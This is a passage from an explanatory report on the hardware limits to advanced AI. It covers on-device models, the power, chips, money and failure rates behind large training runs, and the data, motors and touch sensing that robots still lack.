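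A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In September 2026, the best downloadable model with fewer than 4 billion parameters, MiniCPM5-2B, scored 15 on the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Ling 3.0 Tiny, one of the leading models in the iPhone test, scored 16. Qwen3.8 27B's score of 52 comes from a slightly earlier version of the index, but a small revision is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Larger revisions can change scores substantially. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives that model a score of 20, presumably on a harder version.

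### What small models give up

Small models store fewer facts. On a test that subtracts points for wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10, though the two were equal on the overall index. A version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Artificial Analysis concludes that extra reasoning cannot close this gap, since a model cannot work out a date of birth it never stored. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024, from experiments with invented biographies, that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 8 billion parameters hold at most 2 gigabytes of facts. A phone can partly compensate by searching a stored encyclopedia, if the model has stored enough to search for the right thing.

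Long inputs take up memory as well. Llama 3 8B stores about 131 kilobytes in its key-value cache for each token at 16-bit precision. A text of 16,000 tokens therefore needs 2.1 gigabytes, about half the size of the compressed model, and 128,000 tokens need about 17 gigabytes, more than the phone's total memory. Reading the cache for the 16,000-token text also lowers the maximum speed from 20 tokens a second to 13. Artificial Analysis capped its phone tests at 16,000 tokens, which put models that reason at length at a disadvantage. It found that Qwen3.5 9B, though highly capable, writes far more than is practical on a phone.

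Battery life also limits long reasoning. At the 5 picojoules per bit mentioned earlier for fetching data from outside a chip, reading 4 gigabytes for each token takes 0.16 joules, so writing 20 tokens a second would use 3.2 watts for memory alone. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, or 54,000 joules, enough for about 340,000 tokens over nearly five hours if nothing else used any power. A short reply uses very little energy, but an agent that wrote a million tokens while working on a programming task would need three full charges and 14 hours. A phone also has no fan, and it slows down if it has to give off more than a few watts of heat for long.

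Small models also depend on large ones. Distillation needs a larger model as the teacher, and larger models filter or generate much of the text that improves small ones. Qwen3.8 27B, a small model, reached GPT-5.4's score, but this does not show that anyone could have reached that score first without a large model. If advanced AI follows the same pattern, it will appear first in data centres and reach personal computers months or years later.

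### When a device can call a data centre

Most phones do not need to run advanced AI, because they can send a question to a computer that does. Text takes only a few bytes per token, so even a slow connection is enough. Vikas Chandra and Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi give four reasons for running models locally anyway, which the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* summarises as speed, privacy, cost and working without a connection.

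A round trip to a data centre adds hundreds of milliseconds, but this hardly matters for difficult tasks, which usually take seconds or minutes. Even with the delay, a data centre will often finish them sooner than a small device would, because its processors are much faster. The delay is too long for a hearing aid, whose wearer starts to notice an echo after about ten milliseconds, but cleaning up speech takes a small, specialised network rather than advanced AI.

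Privacy is a stronger reason to run models locally, but it rarely requires a model small enough for a phone. A hospital that cannot send records to an outside company can run a larger model on a graphics card, or a rack of them, in its own building. Local models save money mainly for the company offering the service, because its customers then pay for the hardware and electricity.

Some robots, vehicles and instruments in remote places have to make difficult decisions without a dependable connection. They can often handle routine situations themselves and wait for help with the rest, so compactness is a prerequisite only where waiting is dangerous and the decision is too hard for a model that currently fits on board.

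## Using more chips and power in place of better chips

Developers can make up for less efficient chips in a data centre by buying more of them and the electricity to run them. AI companies have increased their computation mostly in this way. This can substitute for better chips until companies run short of electricity, components or money, or cannot get so many processors to work together.

### The energy in a large training run

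The energy for a training run is

energy = total FLOP ÷ overall FLOP per joule.

The overall efficiency is lower than a chip's rated efficiency because it also reflects cooling, networks and the time processors spend waiting. At 10^12 FLOP/J with 8-bit numbers, a run of 10^28 FLOP takes 10^16 joules, or about 2.8 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Over 100 days, that requires a steady 1.2 gigawatts (GW).

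The best sites of 2026 come close to this efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If it sustained 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, it would do about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s and finish the run in 96 days. Its computing equipment can draw about 946 MW. Adding 40% for cooling and other overheads brings the total to 1.3 GW, so the site would do about 9 × 10^11 FLOP/J.

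| Overall efficiency (8-bit) | Energy for 10^28 FLOP | Power over 100 days | Electricity at $0.10 per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 FLOP/J | 28 TWh | 12 GW | $2.8 billion |
| 10^12 FLOP/J | 2.8 TWh | 1.2 GW | $280 million |
| 10^13 FLOP/J | 0.28 TWh | 120 MW | $28 million |

With a tenfold gain in efficiency, the developer could do the run on 120 MW, or use the original 1.2 GW to train with 10^29 FLOP. But training computation has been growing fivefold a year, which is tenfold every 17 months. If developers can keep up that pace, a tenfold efficiency gain would bring a given training run forward by about a year and a half.

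Greater energy efficiency would save relatively little money, because the data centre itself costs far more than its electricity. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, at $35 billion for about 1.1 GW. If the site lasts five years, 100 days of use accounts for about $1.9 billion of that, nearly seven times the electricity bill for the same period. Efficiency matters to the owners of such sites mainly because a gigawatt of power is hard to obtain.

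### Runs and sites in late 2026

The largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of the run in the example. If Grok 4 was on the fivefold trend when xAI released it in July 2025, the largest runs of late 2026 should be around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, though no developer has confirmed one that large.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessments did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, even though it used more computation. Some observers suspect that it lacked improved methods that other companies had found through experiments. Such experiments also use a great deal of computation. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for only a minority of developers' spending on computation for research and development.

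Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone. Colossus 2 has 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

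The records for power and computing capacity show how much of the growth comes from more electricity and how much from better chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the largest site's power since mid-2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. That makes 2.3-fold growth a year in power and 3.3-fold in computation. Computation per watt therefore improved by about 43% a year, and on a logarithmic scale, extra power accounts for

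ln(2.3) ÷ ln(3.3) ≈ 0.70

of the total. The split was similar in the years before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading AI machines doubled every nine months, and Epoch AI reports that their power requirements doubled every year, which attributes about three quarters of the growth to power.

### Electricity

Power stations are cheap compared with the chips they supply. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimates that an H100 and its share of the supporting equipment need up to 1.7 kilowatts. Building enough gas power capacity to supply them would cost $1,500 to $4,000, depending on whether the power station captures its carbon emissions, while the H100 costs about $30,000. The price of chips per operation is falling faster than their energy use per operation, so the power supply will become a larger share of the total cost. Epoch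 AI expected it to cost about 40% as much as the GPUs by 2030.

Delays in getting power are harder to solve with money. In 2024 the average wait to connect a new power station to the US grid had reached five years, and a new transmission line took about ten. A large transformer could take two years to arrive. Gas and solar plants can be built in less than two years, so some developers generate electricity on site. xAI brought in gas turbines to get its first Memphis data centre running quickly. On-site gas generation avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the owner still needs turbines, permission to run them and a gas pipeline.

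Developers can also reduce the power they need by training for longer, although the total energy stays the same. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Runs cannot keep getting longer, because training methods improve while they are under way. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer that starts a two-year run will finish it using methods a ninth as efficient as the newest ones. Epoch AI thinks runs are unlikely to last more than a year, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

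A training run can also draw power from several regional grids. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that one US developer could get 2 to 45 GW this way by 2030, compared with 1 to 5 GW at a single campus.

### Memory, packaging and chip factories

Using more chips only works if manufacturers can make enough of them. Each AI processor needs logic chips made with an advanced process, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a package that joins them, all of which are scarce. TSMC joins them with a method called CoWoS because, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the logic and the memory. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, even though TSMC had set out to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024.

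Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. That year's shortage was therefore mainly of packaging and memory, and it would have continued even if TSMC had doubled the density of its logic chips.

Epoch AI finds that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic's share stayed at 13% to 14%. Manufacturers can make more high-bandwidth memory by diverting production from ordinary memory, as they did in 2024, but this leaves less for phones and computers.

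Logic chips could become the bottleneck later. The four companies use 12% of the supply of advanced wafers, so they could in principle use about eight times as many, but only by taking all those that now go to makers of phones, computers and other products. They would reach that limit after three annual doublings. TSMC's total wafer capacity grew by only about 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, and a new factory takes years to build.

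Developers in China cannot buy the best chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's Ascend processors and has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's list of research on data centres. US export controls prevent Chinese chip designers from using TSMC's advanced factories, so a shortage of processors is a more likely explanation for the gap than a shortage of electricity.

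### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made $413 billion of capital investments in 2025, 84% more than in 2024. Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Tom's Hardware put the plans at about $725 billion after the companies' first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised their planned spending again in July. Most of this spending is for AI, but much of it pays for computers that serve customers rather than train models.

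In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the investments of these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Growth beyond that point depends on borrowing, outside investors or higher revenue. AI developers are also spending more. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computation at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nevertheless judged that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

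A developer can also increase its computing power faster than the industry does by taking a larger share of existing processors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. This is a one-time gain, and a company that raised its share from 15% to 60% would only quadruple its computing power, which is less than one year of growth at the recent rate.

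### Why a larger machine wastes more time

A million processors can do a million times the arithmetic of one only if each gets its data on time. During training, a model processes a batch of text, works out how each parameter should change, applies the changes and starts on the next batch. Processors can share this work in four ways:

- In data parallelism, each group of processors holds a copy of the model and handles part of the batch. The groups then add up their proposed changes.
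- In tensor parallelism, several processors each calculate part of the same layer.
- In pipeline parallelism, different processors hold different layers and pass results along.
- In expert parallelism, they hold different experts.

Splitting a training run across processors requires them to communicate. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models this communication mathematically. When many processors add together their own versions of a list of numbers and each needs the result, every processor has to receive about two numbers for each entry in the list, however many processors take part. Adding processors to a data-parallel run therefore gives each one less arithmetic to do but almost the same amount of data to receive.

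Combining several methods helps only up to a point. Multiplying two matrices can be pictured as a block whose volume represents the arithmetic and whose surface represents the data that has to move. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that processors communicate least when each takes a cube-shaped piece of the block. With eight times as many processors, each cube has sides half as long, so the arithmetic per processor falls to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Each processor then has to move twice as much data per operation, and as more processors are added, the network eventually cannot keep up.

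Delay, or latency, sets a separate limit. Each layer needs the previous layer's output, and each batch needs the parameters that the previous batch produced. The shortest possible training time is therefore roughly

number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer,

even if the arithmetic takes no time at all. Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but beyond a "critical batch size", adding more text to each batch improves the model less and less.

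Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that utilisation starts to fall at about 10^28 FLOP for a three-month training run on H100s. The fastest connections available in 2024 could raise that threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. At around 10^31 FLOP, delays make a three-month run impossible at any utilisation. They think better connections might raise these limits by at most a factor of 100, and that going further would take larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers. Their model leaves out some communication, so they expect real machines to do somewhat worse.

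A smaller version of the problem already appears in the MLPerf results. The same training task ran only 5.8 times as fast on 10,240 GB300 processors as on 1,024, so the larger machine used 72% more processor time. But the task took less than a minute and a half on the larger machine, and a longer run with a larger model would split across the processors more efficiently.

### Whether newer designs have moved the limit

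Nvidia normally connected H100s at full speed in groups of eight. Its Blackwell racks connect 72 processors at full speed, with twice the bandwidth per processor, and Google links about 9,000 of its TPUs in one network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected fast connections of this kind to raise the limit from 10^28 towards 10^30 FLOP. Newer processors also finish their arithmetic sooner and so need data faster, which offsets some of the benefit. Neither design removes the delays that cause the limit at 10^31 FLOP.

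Nobody has published a test of these predictions at full scale. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a successor to Grok 4 would reach 10^28 FLOP around the middle of 2027. Until then, researchers will not be able to see whether utilisation falls as predicted.

Spreading a training run over distant sites adds little delay. Epoch AI considered data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where each exchange of parameter updates would take 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million exchanges, which would allow about 6 × 10^31 FLOP of training with batches of 60 million tokens.

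The amount of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, every exchange would take about five seconds through one high-end network switch, which limits a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But companies can install more switches and fibre, and Epoch AI expected this to allow runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP by 2030. It concluded that a developer would run short of power first.

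Google has since trained its Gemini 2.5 models, which it described in 2025, across several data centres at once. Microsoft has built a dedicated fibre network between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Neither company has published enough detail to show how much utilisation it loses because of the distance between sites.

Other methods reduce the need for sites to communicate. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts traffic by a factor of hundreds, but the published training runs are far smaller than those for leading models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, is also easier to spread across sites. A distant site can generate attempts on its own and needs only an occasional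 copy of the latest parameters.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast two years on

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training computation could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would mean runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 5,000 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B's. It expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit training to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, but a run would still need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B's, or roughly 6 GW.

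| | Forecast in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training computation | 4-fold a year | 5-fold a year since 2020 |
| Largest single campus | 1–5 GW by 2030 | 1.04 GW in operation, 2.26 GW planned for 2028 |
| Production of AI processors | 30–100% more each year | 2.5 times as much new computing capacity each year |
| First shortage | Power, then packaging and memory | Packaging and memory in 2025 |

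The production figures are compatible. Rahman found that new chips have historically been 36% faster each year. At that rate, 2.5 times as much new capacity takes about 84% more chips. The forecast was less accurate about which shortage would come first, since packaging and memory held back chip production in 2025. However, the forecast was for 2030, and power could still become the tighter limit by then.

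Plans for single sites now fall short of the recent trend. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028, but the largest planned site would have 2.26 GW. Planned computing capacity is also below trend. Meta's Hyperion site is due to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, when the trend would give about 6 million. A 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run would take almost 20 million, which a single site would have in early 2029 if capacity kept doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's list of sites covers only projects under construction and may be missing some. But a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of those opening in early 2028 should already be under construction. Developers will probably have to slow down or train across several sites.

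Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still describes growth to 2030 as feasible. It lists a change in investors' mood, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### When processors fail

Large machines also break down more often. While training Llama 3 in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. It attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory and 35 to network switches and cables. Individual GPUs were quite reliable, with one interruption for every 5.8 years of GPU operation. But when one GPU fails, training normally stops on all of them, because the others need its results. At the same rate, a machine with 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour, and one with a million every three minutes.

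The standard remedy is to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. After a failure, operators replace the broken machine with a spare and restart from the last checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. If a checkpoint takes δ seconds to save and failures are M seconds apart on average, the best interval between checkpoints is about

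√(2δM),

and the share of time lost is about √(2δ/M), not counting the restart itself. Suppose saving takes 30 seconds. With a failure every 3.1 hours, the machine should save every 14 minutes and would lose 7% of its time. With a failure every half hour, it should save every five and a half minutes and would lose 18%. Cutting the saving time to one second would bring the loss back to about 3%, so engineers now keep copies in the memory of neighbouring machines instead of waiting for slower storage.

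Restarts can waste even more time than checkpoints. Meta engineers reported in 2026 that in training on about 100,000 GPUs, each failure stopped the whole machine for about ten minutes, and only 44% of the time went into useful training. They then changed the software so that a failure removed only the group of processors holding one copy of the model. The other groups kept training, and the missing one caught up later. This cut the stall to about three minutes and raised the useful share to 80%. If stalls caused all the lost time, failures occurred every 15 to 18 minutes, about twice as often as expected from the Llama 3 rate.

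Google used a similar approach to train Gemini 2.5 on hardware that failed several times an hour. When part of the machine broke, training paused for tens of seconds and then continued on the rest. Previously, rescheduling the job had taken ten minutes or more. The processors spent 93.4% of the time computing.

These improvements are essential for very large machines. If a machine had a million processors, each failing as often as Meta's H100s did, a three-minute stall after every failure would leave no time for training.

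### Chips that give wrong answers

Some faulty chips keep running but occasionally produce a wrong number without any error message, which makes them harder to notice than chips that stop working. Engineers call this silent data corruption. In 2021, Meta described an ordinary processor that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156, but got most other calculations right. The mistake made some files disappear from a database.

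In training, one wrong number can spread to every copy of the model when the processors combine their updates. Small errors may do no harm, since training tolerates a lot of noise, but a large one can ruin days of work. Meta attributed six of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption, or one every nine days, counting only the errors that somebody noticed. At the same rate per processor, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every day and a half.

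Google looks for these errors by repeating suspicious steps. If the same processors produce different results from the same inputs, at least one is faulty, and comparing intermediate results shows which. During Gemini 2.5's training, Google repeated about 0.25% of the steps and found a hardware error in 6% of those cases, or roughly one in every 6,700 training steps.

### How manufacturers test chips

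Engineers start testing a chip before it is made. They simulate the design, run programs on a slower copy built from reprogrammable chips, and prove mathematically that critical circuits follow their specification. Chip makers took such proofs much more seriously after 1994, when customers discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Simulation can still miss problems that appear only in manufacturing. In 2024 Nvidia had to change part of its Blackwell design because too few of the finished chips worked.

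A correct design does not guarantee a working chip, because dust and small variations in the process damage some copies. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of chips of area A that have none is

e^(−A × D).

An H100 has an area of 8.14 square centimetres. At an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, only 44% of the chips would have no defects. Nvidia therefore designed the chip with 144 processing units and sells it with 132 switched on, so many defective chips remain usable.

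To find the defects, manufacturers touch each chip on the wafer with fine probes and feed in patterns that should produce known outputs. Extra circuits let the tester set and read the chip's internal memory cells directly, since most faults would otherwise be hard to reach from outside. These tests have to be thorough because one bad chip can ruin a package that also contains several expensive memory stacks. Manufacturers test again after packaging, and may run the package hot and at high voltage for hours so that weak parts fail before delivery.

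Some faults still get past testing, because trying every pair of inputs to a 64-bit multiplier would take 2^128 tests, and a fault may appear only at a certain temperature or after years of wear. Meta therefore keeps testing its servers in use, with long tests during maintenance and very short ones alongside normal work.

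## What robots still lack

Advanced AI that only does cognitive work can run in a data centre, and its owners can often make up for weak hardware by buying more of it. AI that must also do physical work needs a machine that can move around and lift and handle objects, and extra processors cannot replace missing parts such as hands. Physical Intelligence (2025), a company that develops AI models for robots, notes that language models can solve olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal level but cannot write down the answer with a pencil. Roboticists call this mismatch Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people find hard are easy for machines, and vice versa.

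Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 60% chance that good, plentiful robots would arrive by 2043 if the earlier steps in their forecast succeeded. Dettmers is more pessimistic.

### Dettmers's case against robots

Dettmers argues that AI able to do everything people do must be able to do physical work, which he calls the largest economic sector. He expects robots to have little effect on that sector. He says robot learning follows scaling laws much like those of language models, but data from the physical world are too expensive to collect and its details are too complex.

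He also thinks most tasks that robots still cannot do are not worth automating. Factories already have specialised machines that are faster and more precise than a general-purpose robot would be, and some Chinese factories are fully automated. Nobody has built a robot that can reliably stitch sleeves to a T-shirt, but he sees little money in building one. He would rather spend two minutes unloading his dishwasher than own a robot to do it.

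The dishwasher example undervalues a general-purpose robot because it prices one task at a time. Two minutes a day is about 12 hours a year, worth $300 at $25 an hour. A robot that did two hours of mixed housework a day would save 730 hours a year, worth about $18,000. Dettmers also leaves out some of the most valuable work, such as caring for elderly people and people with dementia, which a reader suggested in a comment on the post. Whether a task is worth automating affects whether robots are affordable but doesn't determine whether they can be built.

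### Whether robot data cost too much

Ken Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. Training a robot requires video paired with the commands that moved its motors, and the largest such dataset he knew of contained about one year's worth.

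Goldberg considers two shortcuts, simulation and online video, unreliable for teaching robots to handle objects. Simulations work well for flying and walking, but they model friction and small deformations too crudely for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from it. Some researchers have since found that robots learn more from recordings of people if they have first trained on more varied robot data, so such recordings may prove more useful than Goldberg expected.

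Goldberg's preferred solution is to put robots to work on narrow tasks and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. The machines combine learning with conventional engineering, such as geometric motion planning. This combination makes them reliable enough to earn money before anyone has enough data for a general-purpose robot. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake put more weight on learning. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, they argue that data-driven methods are critical for robots to work reliably outside controlled settings.

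Data collection has accelerated. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data in one year, or about 11 years' worth. At that pace, filling Goldberg's gap would take nearly 9,000 years, but if the amount collected doubled every year, it would take about 13 years.

The cost is also less prohibitive than Dettmers suggests. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. Paying people $20 an hour to steer robots for that long would cost $17.5 billion, half of Epoch AI's estimate for building the New Carlisle data centre. Doing it in five years would take about 29,000 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year. At $50,000 each, the robots would add $1.5 billion. The largest AI companies could afford to collect data on this scale, though the recordings would have to cover a huge variety of objects and places,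 and nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, raises a different objection in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. He argues that most projects are collecting the wrong data. Long before AI could transcribe speech, telephone engineers had worked out which parts of the sound people need to understand it. There were also established ways to record what matters in images and text. Touch has no such tradition, and companies such as Tesla and Figure have said they will train humanoids mainly on video. If Brooks is right, another 100,000 years of video would still leave out much of the touch information a robot hand needs. He sees more promise in experiments such as an MIT device that holds a robot hand alongside a person's hand, so that the person feels forces at the joints while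 sensors record what the robot touches.

### Putting a person in control

Researchers can test whether a robot's body or its control is at fault by having a person operate it remotely. If the person succeeds at a task, the body is good enough for that task and the AI needs to improve. Failure is harder to interpret, because a poor view or clumsy controls may be the cause.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) provides one of the clearest comparisons of human and AI control of a robot. In each run, either a person or an AI model controlled a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The operator who started each AI run did not know which model was in control. PhAIL's launch announcement also gives the speed of a person using bare hands.

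| In control | Items per hour | Seconds per item | Share of items moved in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, bare hands | 1,331 | 2.7 | 100% |
| Person, steering the robot | 330 | 11 | 100% |
| OpenPI π0.5 | 64 | 56 | 48.5% |
| Nvidia GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 60 | 47.7% |
| ACT | 44 | 82 | 35.0% |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 200 | 10.8% |

People steering the robot moved every item, so its body was capable of the whole task. They worked four times slower through the robot than without it, and the robot was another five times slower when the best model controlled it. Arkhangelskiy's paper puts this second slowdown at about seven times, partly because it counts a lost item as if it had taken four minutes.

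The models also needed help at least once every four minutes or so, and small changes made them perform worse. GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points when a bin blocked part of the camera's view. Arkhangelskiy trained all four models on about 13 hours of demonstrations using their standard settings, so a company that tuned a model for this job could probably do better. The models did best on spoons, which had the most training data, but with only four kinds of object, it is hard to tell whether the data helped or spoons are easier.

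In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks with a pair of robot arms. In one method, the controls let operators feel forces from the robot. In another, software trained on earlier successes and failures also made the controls resist movements that were likely to go wrong. Operators attempted each task 40 times with each method.

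| Task | Bare hands | Steering with force feedback | Steering with learned guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 22 s (40/40) | 198 s (35/40) | 157 s (39/40) |
| Take a pen and uncap it | 7 s (40/40) | 36 s (36/40) | 31 s (40/40) |
| Pour water | 12 s (40/40) | 87 s (37/40) | 78 s (40/40) |
| Open a box and measure it | 23 s (40/40) | 163 s (34/40) | 144 s (39/40) |
| Pass a cup between arms | 8 s (40/40) | 77 s (38/40) | 60 s (40/40) |
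| Uncover three bowls | 14 s (40/40) | 89 s (36/40) | 78 s (40/40) |
| Pick up a spoon | 19 s (40/40) | 192 s (34/40) | 174 s (38/40) |
| Scoop salt | 9 s (40/40) | 46 s (37/40) | 37 s (40/40) |
| Scoop rice | 11 s (39/40) | 48 s (37/40) | 41 s (39/40) |
| Scoop soybeans | 12 s (38/40) | 54 s (36/40) | 44 s (39/40) |

With guidance, the operators succeeded in 394 of 400 attempts, almost as many as the 397 with their bare hands, but they took about four to nine times as long. With a virtual-reality interface and no such guidance, they succeeded in only 309. Better controls removed most of those failures, so the robot's body did not cause them.

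The controls also account for some of the lost time. In *DexDirect* (2026), people guided a robot arm by hand instead of steering it from a distance. On five tasks for which the paper reports times, including unplugging a USB device and wiping a whiteboard, they were 1.8 to 4.8 times as fast as with TeleDex, a remote-control system. A fourfold slowdown compared with a person under remote control, as in PhAIL, therefore can't be attributed entirely to the robot's body.

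Practice also narrows the gap between remote and manual control. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) measured people moving a fine instrument of the kind used inside the eye. By their fourth attempt, the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds by remote control, and the gap had been shrinking by about 27 seconds per attempt. Under remote control, people moved the instrument along a shorter path than by hand, but in 3.5 times as many separate movements.

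These experiments show that existing robot arms can slowly do many ordinary manual tasks. But the tasks were short and done on a table, and a robot doing a whole job must also keep working for thousands of hours.

### Motors and gears

A small electric motor turns fast but weakly, whereas a robot's joints need to turn slowly and with a lot of force. Holding a 5-kilogram load 0.6 metres from the shoulder takes a torque, or turning force, of

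5 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 29 newton-metres,

not counting the weight of the arm. A motor that produces 0.5 newton-metres needs gears with a ratio of about 60 to 1. The gears multiply the motor's torque by 60, but they also make its spinning part 60², or 3,600, times as hard to set in motion from the outside. If the arm bumps into something, it hits hard and yields little. With a ratio of 10 to 1 the joint would yield far more easily, but it would need a motor six times as strong and probably much heavier.

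Robots also use power to hold a position, because current flows through their motors even when nothing moves. The heat from this current rises with the square of the torque, so doubling the load quadruples the heat. Motors are therefore often limited by how quickly they can get rid of heat.

Robot arms are still heavy for what they lift. Each arm that Zhou and colleagues used weighs about 14 kilograms and can carry 3.5 kilograms. An adult's arm weighs around 4 kilograms and can lift more than twice as much, at least briefly. Part of the difference is deliberate, since makers limit the force of robot arms that work near people.

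The strongest common magnets, which contain the rare earth neodymium, are already good enough for useful robots. Supply is more of a problem, because China makes most of them. In April 2025, China restricted exports of several other rare earths used in heat-resistant magnets. Elon Musk later said the restrictions were affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Manufacturers could use weaker magnets, but the motors would be heavier.

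The main obstacle for gears is the cost of making precise parts that last. A $20,000 robot that works for 10,000 hours costs $2 an hour, before repairs and electricity, but one that wears out after 1,000 hours costs $20 an hour. Purchase prices have fallen quickly. In 2025, the Chinese company Unitree announced a small humanoid, the R1, starting at $5,900. It runs for only about an hour per charge, and the basic version has no working fingers, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of a robot that can do a person's job.

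### Hands and touch

Hands are a weaker point than arms. Brooks reports that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Most industrial robots use two parallel fingers or suction cups. According to Figure, the forearm, which contains the mechanisms that move the wrist and hand, failed more often than any other part of its humanoid during a trial at a BMW factory.

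Research hands can nevertheless grip a range of objects. In *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026), an operator who could see but not feel what the hand was doing attempted ten kinds of grasp 20 times each. Every kind succeeded at least 80% of the time. A grasp counted as successful if the object stayed in place when the hand turned 90 degrees. Holding an object this way is easier than using a tool, and one drop in five attempts would be too many for most jobs.

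A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Her brain and fingers were the same both times, so this is close to the reverse of the remote-control test, with a capable controller but poor touch.

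People steering robots also do better with touch feedback. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), it raised nine operators' average success rate on each of six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points. With it, they finished some tasks faster, such as moving an egg, but took 40% longer to pass an object from one robot hand to the other. The gains are modest, and nine people are too few to measure them precisely, but the feedback was also much cruder than human touch.

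Laboratories can already make sensitive touch sensors. It is harder to cover a whole hand with them, connect them through moving joints, and make the surface withstand constant rubbing. This requires better soft materials and cheaper manufacturing. Brooks adds that roboticists do not yet know which touch signals to record.

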